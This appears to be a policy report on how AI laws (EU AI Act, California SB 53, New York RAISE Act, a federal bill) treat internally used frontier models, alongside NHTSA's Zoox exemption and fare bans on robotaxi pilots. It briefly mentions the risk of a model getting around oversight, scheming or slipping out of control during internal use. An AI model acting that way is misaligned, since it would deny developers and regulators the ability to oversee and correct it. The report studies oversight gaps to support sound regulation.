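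The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a report on a new model's risks before they deploy it. Dunlin's model never leaves the company, so Dunlin doesn't have to publish a report.

SB 53 does regulate internal use in other ways. A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months,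 or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

The law does not define "extensively", which Kwon and Casper call a critical ambiguity because the word could refer to hours of use, the number of users or how much the company relies on the results. The word matters only in deciding when Dunlin must review its safeguards. The duty to send summaries has no such threshold, so Dunlin would owe them for any assessments it made in January. Because Dunlin writes the framework, it could choose a generous definition of "extensively" there, but it must then comply with that definition. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, note that neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard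 for these frameworks.

California's regular updates are unlikely to close the gap. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the requirement does not cover "deploy" or "extensively".

### New York's filing requirement

New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to be closer to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. New York can seek up to $1 million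 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's cap is $1 million for each, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Kwon and Casper report that New York, like California, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party and uses the same undefined phrase about extensive internal use. Delaney and colleagues describe the two laws' text as substantially identical, which suggests that New York's law also includes California's exception for outside evaluators.

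New York goes further than California in one respect. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model even partly in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the costs, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if its contents change materially. Because "develop" and "operate" cover activity inside a company, the requirement would apply to Dunlin from the first day of testing. But it is more like vehicle registration than a driving test, since the state learns who is building frontier models and the developer can carry on once it has filed.

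The final law also gives New York's financial regulator broad power to make rules. The regulator could presumably use that power to define "extensively" for large developers with any operations in New York.

### The proposed federal law

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the federal government much stronger powers than either state has. The Department of Energy would run a testing program. Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and model on request, and those that failed to comply could not deploy.

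However, the bill defines deployment as releasing a model or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer", and Kwon and Casper show how this definition weakens the rest of the bill. Dunlin would arguably have to take part in the program from the start, because the bill covers anyone who develops advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce. But the main sanction is a ban on deployment, which would not affect a company that never intends to release a model. The program is meant to test for scheming and loss of control, which could arise while a model is still in the developer's custody.

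### One model under four laws

The table applies each law to Dunlin at the two dates, treating the federal bill as if Congress had passed it.

| | January: ten researchers test the model | April: it writes most of its successor's training code |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Outside the Act, as research before first use | The system is probably in service; whether the duties on general-purpose models apply is open to dispute |
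| California SB 53 | Not deployed; Dunlin owes summaries of any internal-use risk assessments | Not deployed; Dunlin must also review its safeguards if its own framework treats the use as extensive |
| New York RAISE Act | Not deployed; Dunlin owes the same summaries and needs a disclosure statement on file | Not deployed; as in California, and Dunlin must renew its statement if the information in it has materially changed |
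| Federal bill | Not deployed; Dunlin must supply materials on request | No change |

The EU Act is the only one of the four under which the model's legal status clearly could change between January and April, and none of them requires Dunlin to get approval before its engineers start to rely on the model. There are sensible reasons for the American definitions' focus on custody. Custody is easy to establish, and a customer who receives a model knows that it exists. A custody rule also leaves a company free to experiment on its own premises, where its staff have at least agreed to work with the model. This last reason is much weaker when the model shapes the next product, because any flaw it introduces could later reach customers.

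### Assessments that go out of date

Kwon and Casper identify other gaps besides unclear scope, and even a perfect definition of deployment would not close them. Companies and regulators tend to assess a product at a fixed point, but an internal model keeps changing. Kwon and Casper describe a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the company has disclosed nothing because it judged each change too small to matter. Tern's official made the same mistake with the quarterly requests.

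Dunlin's case is harder in one way, because the model itself might not have changed. Its developers could have frozen its weights in January and given it only new permissions and new work since. Under SB 53, a developer must explain when it considers a model "substantially modified", and a model with the same weights but new access to the training code might not qualify.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, deals with this better. It requires new evaluations when there is a change in a model's "affordances", meaning the tools and access that let it act on the world. A signatory must also update its safety report when it has reasonable grounds to think that events have materially undermined its earlier case, but the signatory decides whether that has happened. The detailed reports are also due only when the developer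 places a model on the market, so for a purely internal model, EU officials would mostly see the company's general safety policy.

Quarterly reporting can also be too slow. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, according to Delaney and colleagues, so nearly all of that period could fall between two summaries. GPT-4 spent about six months inside OpenAI before its release in 2023, and quarterly summaries would have been frequent enough for it. But a model from 2026 can do much more work in six weeks than GPT-4 could in six months.

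### What regulators cannot see

When Uber sent self-driving cars onto San Francisco's streets in 2016, the DMV wrote to the company the same day. Officials have nothing to notice when a model stays inside a company, because there are no customers to complain and no outside researchers to probe it. Kwon and Casper point out that this makes some regulatory powers circular. An agency may demand details only from developers covered by the law, but it needs those details to find out which developers are covered and what they are running. California has a similar problem with Level 2 cars.

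New York's filing requirement solves part of this by making developers identify themselves, but the filings don't show which internal models they have or what those models do. The confidential summaries in both states also help, but they contain the company's conclusions rather than its test results, and neither law gives officials a way to verify those conclusions. Employees can report what the summaries leave out, and SB 53 protects those who work on the most serious safety risks if they do. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protection in New York's law.

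Developers can fairly object that more disclosure puts trade secrets at risk, and that a government office holding details of unreleased models would attract spies. Kwon and Casper take this objection seriously, but reply that other industries already give regulators confidential information. American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before the trials begin. These examples show that confidential inspection is possible, but not that it could be set up quickly for AI, because both rely on large, expert agencies that took decades to build.

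### Classifying by function or by computing power

Kwon and Casper set out two ways to define which internal uses a rule covers, without choosing between them. A regulator could judge by function, asking whether the organization relies on the model for important work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with weaker safeguards than a public version would. Or a regulator could set a fixed threshold, such as the total computing power a company can use to run a model before certain duties begin. The functional test tracks the actual risk more closely but depends on what the company reports. A threshold is easier to verify but can cover harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

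The 10^26 figure in SB 53 measures the computing power used to train a model, which is the same for Dunlin in January and in April. It can be used to establish which companies and models the law covers, but not to distinguish testing from deployment. The cap that Kwon and Casper describe applies to inference, the computing that a model uses while it works, which rises as staff use the model more.

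Even so, the amount of use can be a poor measure of its importance. Dunlin's researchers might put the model through 200,000 test problems in one week of January. In April, a single copy with permission to edit the training code might complete only 500 tasks in a week but matter far more. A cap low enough to cover the April work would interrupt the safety tests. Dunlin could also train several variants of the model and keep each under the cap, unless the regulator counted them together.

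Judging by function shows the difference between January and April. An inspector could ask what would happen to the successor's schedule if Dunlin switched the model off for a week. In January this would only delay the tests, but in April it would stall the project. Companies could slant their answers, as they can with any question about purpose, but an auditor with access to their records could check those answers against much of the evidence. Software teams routinely log who or what wrote each change to their code, and a model needs credentials to reach a training cluster.

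Computing power, for training and for inference, is a sensible way to decide which developers must keep records and open them to inspection, because a company can predict whether it will exceed the threshold and an outsider can check. A model's function should determine when the duties of deployment begin. Of the three functional signs, access is the easiest to verify, so a regulator could start with a rule that a model counts as deployed once it can change the code, data or computers that its developer uses to train other models.

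That rule would apply to Dunlin in February if the engineers fixing bugs let the model edit training code directly. Many of them would reasonably object that they were still trying it out. Applying the rule that early would be little burden if Dunlin only had to notify a regulator and reassess the model. But if Dunlin had to stop and wait for approval, it would have a strong reason to keep new models away from realistic work, and would learn less about them before relying on them.

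## Writing the limits of a test into the permission

On August 4, NHTSA (2025) sent Zoox a ten-page letter that let the company carry members of the public on public roads in a car with no brake pedal, subject to 28 conditions. NHTSA tried to block most of the ways a test can grow, but Zoox's cars were already on the road when the agency started drafting the letter.

### How Zoox came to need a letter

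American carmakers normally certify for themselves that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and may then sell it or drive it on public roads without asking NHTSA to approve it. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and glass, but none sets requirements specifically for self-driving software, as NHTSA's proposed rule *ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) explains. A company can therefore put such software in a compliant car without NHTSA's approval, but a car that lacks required equipment generally needs an exemption.

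On June 30, 2022, Zoox certified that its vehicle, which had no driving controls, met every applicable standard. Zoox (2022) later pointed out that it had told NHTSA in advance. The agency demanded an explanation that September and opened a formal inquiry in March 2023. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), the agency wanted to know how far Zoox had relied on its own test procedures or on its own judgment that some standards did not apply to such an unusual car.

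In 2024, three NHTSA employees inspected vehicles at a Zoox site in Las Vegas and found "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. NHTSA sent Zoox the inspection report in December but did not publish it. The Washington Post got a copy from state officials, and its account appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025). Most of the missing equipment, such as mirrors, wipers and the brake pedal, is meant to help a human driver, which Zoox's car can't have. But the inspectors also found the wrong type of glass in the windshields, which could matter to passengers in a crash even without a human driver.

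Zoox maintained that it had certified the car in good faith. The claim had some basis, because NHTSA had already accepted that a driverless car could lack a steering wheel, and Zoox argued that this left the status of other controls unclear.

NHTSA can exempt vehicles for limited purposes, including research, demonstrations and competitive racing. It had historically used this power for imports, but in April 2025 it opened the exemptions to American-built vehicles for non-commercial research and demonstration (NHTSA, 2025). Zoox applied on June 5. Its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) said that Zoox understood its cars would stay on the road while NHTSA considered the request, and that it expected an exemption to resolve the inquiry. NHTSA granted the exemption two months later and closed the inquiry the same day.

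### What the conditions limit

The main conditions correspond fairly well to the ways a test grows.

| What NHTSA required | Growth it limits |
|---|---|
| Only cars on an attached list may run; more cars of the same model need separate permission | Scale |
| No more than 50 cars at a time until Zoox has reported on a full month and met NHTSA | Scale |
| Only listed roads and areas, at up to 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 in Foster City and 45 in Clark County, Nevada | Scale, people exposed |
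| No children under 8, and nobody under 18 without an adult | People exposed |
| A trained remote assistant on duty, attentive at all times and ready to have any car stop or pull over | Loss of supervision |
| No revenue from fares | Money |
| Fresh permission for any change in operation | All kinds, depending on how one reads "change" |

Zoox could lift the 50-car limit without NHTSA's agreement. It had to file a month's report, supply some performance figures for August, meet the agency and "reasonably" consider any feedback. Zoox did not have to achieve any particular result, so a bad month would not by itself have kept the limit in place, although NHTSA could have suspended the whole permission. The limit may not have held back many cars, since the inquiry had covered only 64 and Zoox had taken some of those off the road. The list of permitted vehicles was a firmer control, because Zoox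 could not add a car until NHTSA had approved it. A regulator that wants the results of a first stage to matter should state the results it expects and require its own written consent to the next stage.

NHTSA limited the locations in a similar way. Zoox's request had mentioned Austin and Miami as eventual sites, but NHTSA permitted only the three places where the cars were already running. Engadget's *Zoox is bringing its robotaxi to new cities* reports that in 2026 Zoox announced plans for Austin and Miami, where the letter had given it no authority to carry riders.

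The published conditions do not limit the number of riders. Zoox had proposed to serve "a select, invited group", while NHTSA's letter describes a service for "members of the public". By spring 2026 the company had served 350,000 riders and had about 500,000 people on its waitlist, according to CBT News. A cap on cars limits how many people can ride at once, but even a small fleet can carry many people over a year. If NHTSA wanted the riders to remain a select group, it needed to cap their number or define who could be invited.

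Zoox must tell riders before they board that the car is part of a demonstration and exempt from some safety standards, and it must display the exemption inside and outside the car. But pedestrians and other drivers hear about the program only through general publicity, such as press releases and community outreach.

The purpose of the test is the hardest thing to enforce under this letter. NHTSA approved a program to learn from early riders and to demonstrate a ride-hail service. A successful demonstration looks the same as the service itself, so an inspector would struggle to show that Zoox had moved from one to the other. The published letter doesn't specify any question that Zoox had to answer or any finding that would complete the demonstration. A short research plan would have given the inspector something to compare the trips with.

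Other conditions depend on information that Zoox or its cars must supply. The cars may not operate in heavy smoke, but the software that led to Zoox's July 2026 recall could fail to detect it. A ban on driving in certain conditions works only if the car, or someone watching it, can recognize them. The public also cannot check some of the limits, because NHTSA withheld the vehicle list, the maps and the detailed rules for remote operation in response to confidentiality requests. A San Francisco official who sees a Zoox car cannot tell from the published letter whether it is on the list or how many other cars its remote assistant is watching.

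NHTSA itself gets much more information. Zoox must report a crash or injury within one business day, and lesser events, such as a traffic citation or a car stuck in a lane for more than two minutes, within five. Each month it must list every unplanned intervention by remote staff, unplanned disengagement of the driving system, loss of connection longer than 15 seconds, and instance of braking or acceleration harder than about half the force of gravity. It also reports each car's mileage so NHTSA can calculate rates per mile. Zoox must keep video of the events it lists each month for at least four months and let NHTSA inspect the cars on request.

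None of this reporting stops a test from growing, but it gives NHTSA grounds for deciding whether to allow more testing or to change, suspend or revoke the permission. The agency may take any of these steps at its discretion, and the letter doesn't require it to prove a defect first.

The permission also expired on August 4, 2026. Zoox then had 15 days to prove that it had exported or destroyed the cars, or to certify that it would keep them off public roads. Without such a rule, a company could finish a test with a fleet of noncompliant cars and an incentive to keep using them. The expiration did not end the service, however, because NHTSA (2026) had granted Zoox a commercial exemption that took effect four days earlier.

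### Condition 14 and the meaning of "change"

Condition 14 covers changes the drafters could not foresee. Zoox must request and receive permission before running the cars in any way inconsistent with its application or the letter. NHTSA wants "change" to be "broadly construed to include any alteration of the Vehicle operation", and gives the cars' operating conditions, capabilities and routes as examples. It asks for at least 45 days to respond.

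If a permission only lists prohibitions, the company may do whatever the drafter forgot to prohibit. Condition 14 largely reverses this by holding Zoox to its own description of the program. A vague application is then a problem for the company, because it may have to show that a new activity was part of the plan. If the agency is too busy to answer, Zoox has to wait, because silence does not count as approval, although it usually does under Article 60 of the EU's AI Act.

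Read literally, though, "any alteration" would cover a new pickup point or an extra shift of remote staff. If Zoox asked about every such change, NHTSA would have trouble finding the important requests among the trivial ones. Zoox could also ask about none of them and argue later that nobody had taken the words literally. When it discussed its separate program of longer exemptions in June, NHTSA (2025) acknowledged that static terms are often hard to draft because automated driving operations change as the technology matures. A few examples of changes that do not need permission would have made condition 14 easier to obey and enforce.

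The letter treats software more flexibly. Condition 15 lets Zoox use a specified version or any later one with at least the same level of functionality, and in practice Zoox is the first to judge whether a version qualifies. This is a large exception, since new software can change how every car in the fleet drives, and a version with more functions can still have new faults.

But a 45-day wait for every update would be dangerous too. Zoox's cars had been crossing lane lines unnecessarily at or near intersections, and by December 19, 2025, the company had put new software in every car on public roads, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025). Keeping the old software in use while NHTSA considered a request would not have made anyone safer. A sensible compromise would let the company install a repair at once, provided it told the regulator the same day what had changed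 and how it had tested the new version. Software that let the cars do something new, such as drive in heavier rain, would still need permission beforehand.

Condition 14 also would not have stopped Tern, the invented robotaxi company, from expanding gradually, because Tern asked permission for every change. The condition does not specify what NHTSA should compare a request with. A drafter could fix this by requiring each request to describe the whole operation as it would be after the change, alongside the one the original safety review covered. Tern's last request would then have described a paid, driverless, seven-day service alongside the original ten supervised cars, which carried staff on fixed routes.

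### The school shuttle at Babcock Ranch

A company and a regulator can easily disagree about what a permission covers, as NHTSA learned in 2018. That March, it let the transport operator Transdev import a driverless shuttle for testing and demonstration. Such projects were usually small; from 2016 through 2024, the agency exempted 347 imported automated vehicles for 295 projects. Transdev ran the shuttle at Babcock Ranch, a planned community in southwest Florida, and in the fall began taking children to and from school. NHTSA ordered the company to stop in a letter dated October 17, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Orders Autonomous School Shuttle to Stop Operating*.

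According to Transdev (2018), no more than five students rode the shuttle, on five Fridays, for three blocks. It ran on private roads at up to 8 mph with a safety monitor on board, and the families had given permission. Parents and children already rode the same shuttle on weekends. Transdev believed NHTSA had approved "ridership by adults and children using the same route", and that the approval covered the trip to school.

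NHTSA disagreed. It said Transdev had asked to use the shuttle for a specific demonstration, "not as a school bus", and had not disclosed the new use or received approval for it. The agency called the use unlawful and warned that it could seek a civil penalty, void the import authorization or have the shuttle exported. Transdev ended the pilot a week early.

Transdev defined its permission by the vehicle, the route and the kinds of people on board, and by its account none of these had changed. NHTSA defined it by the purpose of the trips. Purpose mattered because federal rules classify a school bus partly by its use. *NHTSA Directs Operator of Driverless Shuttle to Stop Transporting Children* (Schlosser, 2018) quotes the definition from NHTSA's letter, which covers a bus "likely to be used significantly" to take students to or from school or related events. A child could therefore ride the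 shuttle to a friend's house but not to school, even along the same street.

An approval for adults and children on a given route is consistent with both positions unless it also limits the purposes of the trips or defines when a new purpose counts as a change. Neither side publicly cited such a term. NHTSA told Transdev that if it had known about the plan, it would have considered whether the shuttle met the rules for school buses and whether the children needed extra protection. NHTSA had evidently not considered school trips when it gave its approval, so it had no reason to write a condition about them.

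UPI called the episode an apparent "regulatory misunderstanding", which fairly describes how Transdev read the approval but is generous about its conduct. Transdev told Schlosser that it did not refer to the shuttle as a school bus, and that school-bus specifications did not apply because the local charter school was not involved. The developer of Babcock Ranch said anyone could ride. But photographs show a yellow shuttle with the word "school" on the front, and a company that makes a test vehicle look like a school bus has good reason to check with the regulator first.

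There was reason for a federal order even though the shuttle carried only five children at 8 mph, because low speed does not remove every risk. In February 2020, a passenger fell from her seat in an EZ10, the same type of shuttle, in Columbus, Ohio. Knight's *NHTSA OKs EasyMile's Resumption of U.S. Passenger Operations* reports that NHTSA paused the shuttles and that their manufacturer, EasyMile, had to add seat belts. Five Fridays without incident in Florida were too few to show whether children were safe in the shuttle.

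The Zoox letter would resolve much of a similar dispute. It requires seat belts at every seat, sets age limits and requires the company to ask before changing its operation. But the examples of change in condition 14 do not include riders or purposes. If Zoox had started a daily school run inside its permitted area, with a parent in every car, its lawyers could have repeated Transdev's argument that the vehicle, the roads and the permitted riders were unchanged. NHTSA would probably have won on the words "any alteration", but it could have avoided the argument by adding riders and purposes to its examples.

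### Did the letter excuse Zoox or bring it under control?

Months before the letter, Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Post that Zoox's strategy was to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". What followed fits that description, as Zoox put its cars on the road under its own certificate, kept them there after inspectors disputed it, and then received an exemption. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the inquiry, calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying the cars when it could have sought an exemption. But NHTSA closed the case because Zoox now had one, and the summary contains no final ruling on whether the 2022 certification was valid.

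The disputed certificate had also helped Zoox with another regulator. In December 2024, the month NHTSA issued its inspection report, Zoox asked the CPUC to excuse its robotaxi from three provisions of the rules for charter-party carriers. Zoox (2025) acknowledged that it had supported the request by stating that the car was certified to all applicable federal standards. This was literally true, because Zoox had certified the car itself. The CPUC granted the request.

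This history could discourage other companies from following the rules. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in January 2025 that its cars had human controls because the law required them. A competitor could conclude from Zoox's history that it would do better to build the car it wanted and negotiate afterward.

There is also a good case for what NHTSA did. Before August 4, it could investigate Zoox and perhaps force a recall. After that, it also had a list of permitted cars, a map and monthly reports, and could withdraw the permission at its discretion. Zoox also had to cover or remove its claims of full compliance, and it had stopped using certain 2023 cars on public roads. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *NHTSA Issues First-Ever Demonstration Exemption to American-Built Automated Vehicles* (2025) quotes the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, calling the exemption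 "a win-win for safety and innovation".

Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies autonomous vehicles, told the Post that the inspection's findings did not necessarily make the vehicle unsafe and had no bearing on how well it handled traffic. Permanently banning a driverless car because it lacked mirrors for a driver would have been hard to justify. The windshield glass is a more serious issue, and none of the published conditions addresses it.

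The Babcock Ranch case suggests why the letter was useful. Transdev held a permission, so NHTSA could accuse it of breaking the terms, and the school service ended within weeks. Zoox claimed it didn't need a permission, and its cars kept running throughout the 29-month inquiry into that claim. By accepting the letter, Zoox gave NHTSA a much quicker way to stop it in the future.

The letter brought Zoox's cars under control, but NHTSA gave up more than it needed to. It could have both ruled on the 2022 certification and granted the exemption. It could also have told Zoox to keep the cars off public roads during the two months the agency spent on the application. Zoox had not yet opened its service to the public, so a pause would have delayed some testing without depriving any customers of rides.

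## Deciding whether a test may charge money

NHTSA let Zoox carry the public but not charge for the rides, and California has set the same limit on robotaxi tests since 2018. An official may struggle to tell a demonstration from a service but can easily find out whether a passenger paid.

### California's ban on fares

DMV rules of April 2018 barred fees and other compensation for test rides, according to the first draft of the CPUC's *Decision Authorizing a Pilot Test Program for Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2018). The CPUC built its two pilot programs, one with safety drivers and one without, on those rules.

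Before the commissioners voted on the draft on May 31, Waymo asked the CPUC to let any company with a DMV deployment permit charge fares immediately or, failing that, to open a pilot with fares. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a trade association, made a similar request. Their argument was reasonable because the DMV didn't forbid fares once it had approved a car for deployment.

Commissioner Liane Randolph, who wrote the draft, turned them down. She said free rides reflect the nature of a pilot and would make passengers "more mindful of their experiences" (Leftlane News, *California allows driverless prototypes to carry passengers*, 2018). Passengers who noticed they were in a test would give more useful feedback to the companies and the CPUC.

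The CPUC banned companies from charging for rides regardless of which DMV permit they held, so a company could not charge even if the DMV had judged its car ready for deployment. Safety alone can't explain the ban, which also kept companies from starting permanent service before the CPUC had written any rules for it.

Randolph's reason is plausible, but the CPUC offered no evidence that people are more attentive when they ride for free. Someone who has paid $20 for a bad trip may complain more than someone who got it for nothing. Any effect probably fades, since a person taking a twentieth free ride home has little reason to think of it as an experiment. Under the pilot rules, companies already had to give passengers a more direct reminder by telling them that the car was autonomous and getting their consent.

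The CPUC also had to explain why it could regulate free rides. Its authority over charter-party carriers covers transport "for compensation". General Motors and its self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, argued that this excluded test cars, partly because the DMV did not allow compensation for test rides. The CPUC cited a 1964 precedent under which free transport still counts as compensated "if the organization sponsoring the trip receives a business benefit". Rider feedback and public recognition of the brand were such benefits.

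Under this reasoning, a free robotaxi ride counts as compensated, so the CPUC can regulate it, but the ride is still allowed in a pilot because the pilot rules forbid only monetary compensation. But the CPUC had acknowledged that companies benefit from giving free rides, and the DMV's rules also barred compensation, without defining it. If the DMV had read the word as broadly as the CPUC did, no company could have given the public a ride in a test car.

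### Paid service under a separate permission

In December 2019, the CPUC asked whether it had learned enough to allow fares. Robotaxi companies said it had. Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cited the amount of testing and the variety of companies involved, and others argued that paid trips would produce data closer to real service. Lyft and Zoox wanted fares to help cover their operating costs. Business groups, the California Council for the Blind and Mothers Against Drunk Driving also supported allowing fares.

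The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance objected that fares would encourage companies to deploy at scale before anyone understood the effects. Los Angeles's transportation department argued that a test should serve safety and other public goals, not raise revenue. If the CPUC did allow fares, the department wanted the money to pay for accessibility and equity programs.

San Francisco's transportation agencies also opposed fares in their first comments. Three weeks later, they proposed letting companies charge during the pilot but requiring them to show progress toward the CPUC's goals before getting a deployment permit, as SFMTA later recounted. Under this plan, fares would no longer have distinguished a test from a service, and a company's results would have mattered more. The agencies also wanted paid tests to require city approval, but the CPUC refused to give cities what it considered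 a veto.

In November 2020, the CPUC kept the pilots free and created separate deployment programs in which companies could charge. Its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) explains that seven companies had joined the pilot for cars with safety drivers and had driven more than 600,000 miles. The CPUC accepted that a free pilot differs from paid service for both customer and company, and concluded that fares were the appropriate next step. Streetsblog SF's *Pros and Cons of the California Public Utility Commission Decision* (2020) welcomed the clear line this drew between a pilot and full deployment.

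The evidence was weaker for driverless cars. When the CPUC authorized fares for them, it had not issued any permits for its driverless pilot, so all 600,000 miles came from cars with a trained person inside. Waymo had argued that the case for fares was the same with or without a driver. That may be true of what companies can learn about customers by charging them, but trips with a driver provide little evidence about what happens to passengers who are alone in a car that gets stuck.

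The CPUC relied on other safeguards to fill this gap. A company needed a DMV deployment permit before it could charge fares, and a driverless service also needed a passenger safety plan that the public could review. To get the permit, a manufacturer had to show that it had designed its system to obey traffic law, had tested the cars, and was itself satisfied that they were safe.

The 2020 arrangement is still better than simply banning fares. In 2018, the CPUC banned fares to remind riders that they were in a test. From 2020, a company could charge fares only after another agency had reviewed its cars for deployment, so a request to charge made officials consider whether the cars were ready.

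### Commerce under a federal exemption

Federal law gives NHTSA more freedom. The agency exempted Zoox's cars under section 30114(a) of the vehicle safety statute, which lets it set the terms it considers necessary and does not mention fares.

Zoox argued in a footnote to its June 2025 application that Section 30114 does not expressly prohibit commercial activity. It cited a 1995 letter in which NHTSA waived a ban on leasing an exempted vehicle and stated that the section "imposes no limitations on the agency's exemption authority".

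This reading of the statute seems right, but it helped Zoox less than it might appear. If the section doesn't limit the terms NHTSA can set, NHTSA can forbid fares as freely as it can allow them. Zoox didn't press the point and offered to take no revenue "directly from customer fares" through its app. That promise would still let a casino pay Zoox to drive its guests home. To keep money out of a test, a drafter should ban payment for rides from anyone, including sponsors and advertisers.

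NHTSA has usually prohibited fares and delivery fees under these exemptions. It explained why in its January 2025 proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary national program for overseeing automated vehicles. Once an operation earns revenue, officials find it hard to separate the company's research from its commercial motives. NHTSA said that banning commerce sets "a bright line" and makes it harder for a company to use research as a pretext. It had a similar concern in 1993 about people who might import a noncompliant car for display and then drive it for fun.

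AV STEP would have replaced the bright-line rule with case-by-case judgment. Exempted vehicles could have done some commercial work "as long as that commercialization did not undermine the public purposes" of the exemption. Applicants would have had to disclose the commercial activity, explain how the vehicles still served research or another permitted purpose, and show that this purpose benefited the public as well as the company. NHTSA suggested better accessibility, environmental gains and more efficient transport as possible public benefits, but chose not to define those benefits in advance.

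This public-interest test would have been a poor way to tell research from service. Almost any robotaxi company can say that it helps people who cannot drive, and a mature taxi service may help them more than an experiment does. NHTSA's proposal also included a more promising requirement that the purpose be proportionate to the size of the operation, so a company that asked to run more vehicles would need a larger research interest. NHTSA gave the example of a company that claimed to study rural mobility while driving mostly in cities. An official could use the same approach to ask why a study of left turns needs 500 cars, whether or not passengers pay.

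NHTSA never tried any of this, because it withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. Its stated reasons had little to do with fares. NHTSA had wanted the program to cover a substantial share of automated driving, but the comments suggested that few companies would join. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes one industry group's warning that for most applicants the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits. The National Safety Council objected instead that the program should be mandatory. Commenters also disagreed about using independent assessors and how the program would fit with state rules.

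Without AV STEP, federal practice resembles California's. NHTSA decides demonstration exemptions like Zoox's by letter. A company that wants to sell noncompliant vehicles or run them commercially can apply for a general exemption under section 30113. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency must then publish the application, invite comments, and find that the exemption meets one of four statutory grounds and serves the public interest. One ground is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards. A company that wants to charge must therefore make its case in public, which Zoox did not have to do for its demonstration.

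### Fares during a pilot in China

Chinese cities have let companies charge fares while a program is still officially a pilot. In November 2021, Beijing allowed Baidu and Pony.ai to charge for rides in a suburban district, with safety staff on board and no more than 100 cars in an area of about 60 square kilometers. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu charge for rides in cars with no staff inside, starting with five cars in each city during the day.

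Officials in these cities kept the tests small by setting the area, the number of cars and the level of supervision, and treated fares as one more condition of the permission. In its first months, Baidu's paid service in Wuhan exposed far fewer people to driverless cars than Zoox's free rides later did in the United States, so a regulator who looked only at fares would have misjudged which service exposed more people.

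The small scale did not last, and by 2024 Baidu was running several hundred cars in Wuhan. Fares were probably not the main cause of the growth, since Chinese cities compete to attract the industry and Baidu had its own reasons to expand. But once a pilot earns money, the company has one more reason to ask for a higher cap, and passengers who rely on the service may support the request.

### The American rule for experimental medical devices

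The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets a company charge patients or doctors for an unapproved device it is studying, but only enough to recover the costs of manufacturing, research, development and handling (21 CFR 812.7). The company may not promote or test-market the device, claim that it is safe or effective for the use under study, or unduly prolong the study. If the data show that the FDA could not justify approving a high-risk device, the company must promptly end the study.

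The limit on price would barely restrict robotaxi companies. Developers have spent billions of dollars on research, so a company could charge full taxi fares for years without recovering its costs. Officials would also have to audit the company's accounts to enforce the limit, whereas under a complete ban on charging they only have to check whether anyone paid.

The FDA's other restrictions would be more useful. A robotaxi company can advertise its free rides and build a long waitlist, which makes the test harder to stop. A ban on promotion would limit this while still letting the company recruit the riders it needs. The rule against prolonging a study would do more, because an official has to know what a test was meant to find out before deciding that it has lasted too long. If the rule had applied to Zoox, it would have required a research plan, which NHTSA's published letter lacked.

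### What a fare ban achieves

A fare ban is easy to enforce, and few other limits on a test are as clear to both regulators and companies. An inspector can book a ride and check the receipt without examining the company's software or arguing about its intentions. The company also knows exactly when it would be breaking the rule.

The ban also makes growth expensive. By month 15, Tern, the invented robotaxi company, makes 1,400 trips a week. Suppose each trip costs it $15. If the rides are free, Tern loses $21,000 a week, and doubling the service roughly doubles the loss. At its proposed fare of $3, Tern still loses $16,800 a week. But at $20 a ride it makes $7,000 a week, and every extra trip adds to its profit. The ban therefore matters most when a company is close to covering its costs, which is when it has the strongest reason to expand.

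A company with a rich parent can ignore that pressure for a long time. Amazon can afford Zoox's losses, and Zoox carried hundreds of thousands of riders before it could charge any of them. A small competitor with equally safe cars might run out of money during the same test. Lyft and Zoox's request for help with operating costs was reasonable, and a regulator who bans fares should make the free stage no longer than the evidence requires.

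The claim that paid rides produce better data is only partly convincing. People who pay choose different trips from people who ride for free, so a company needs paying customers to learn about prices and demand, but not to learn whether a car can recognize smoke or a cyclist. The company can also ask people who ride for free to travel at the times and on the routes engineers want to study.

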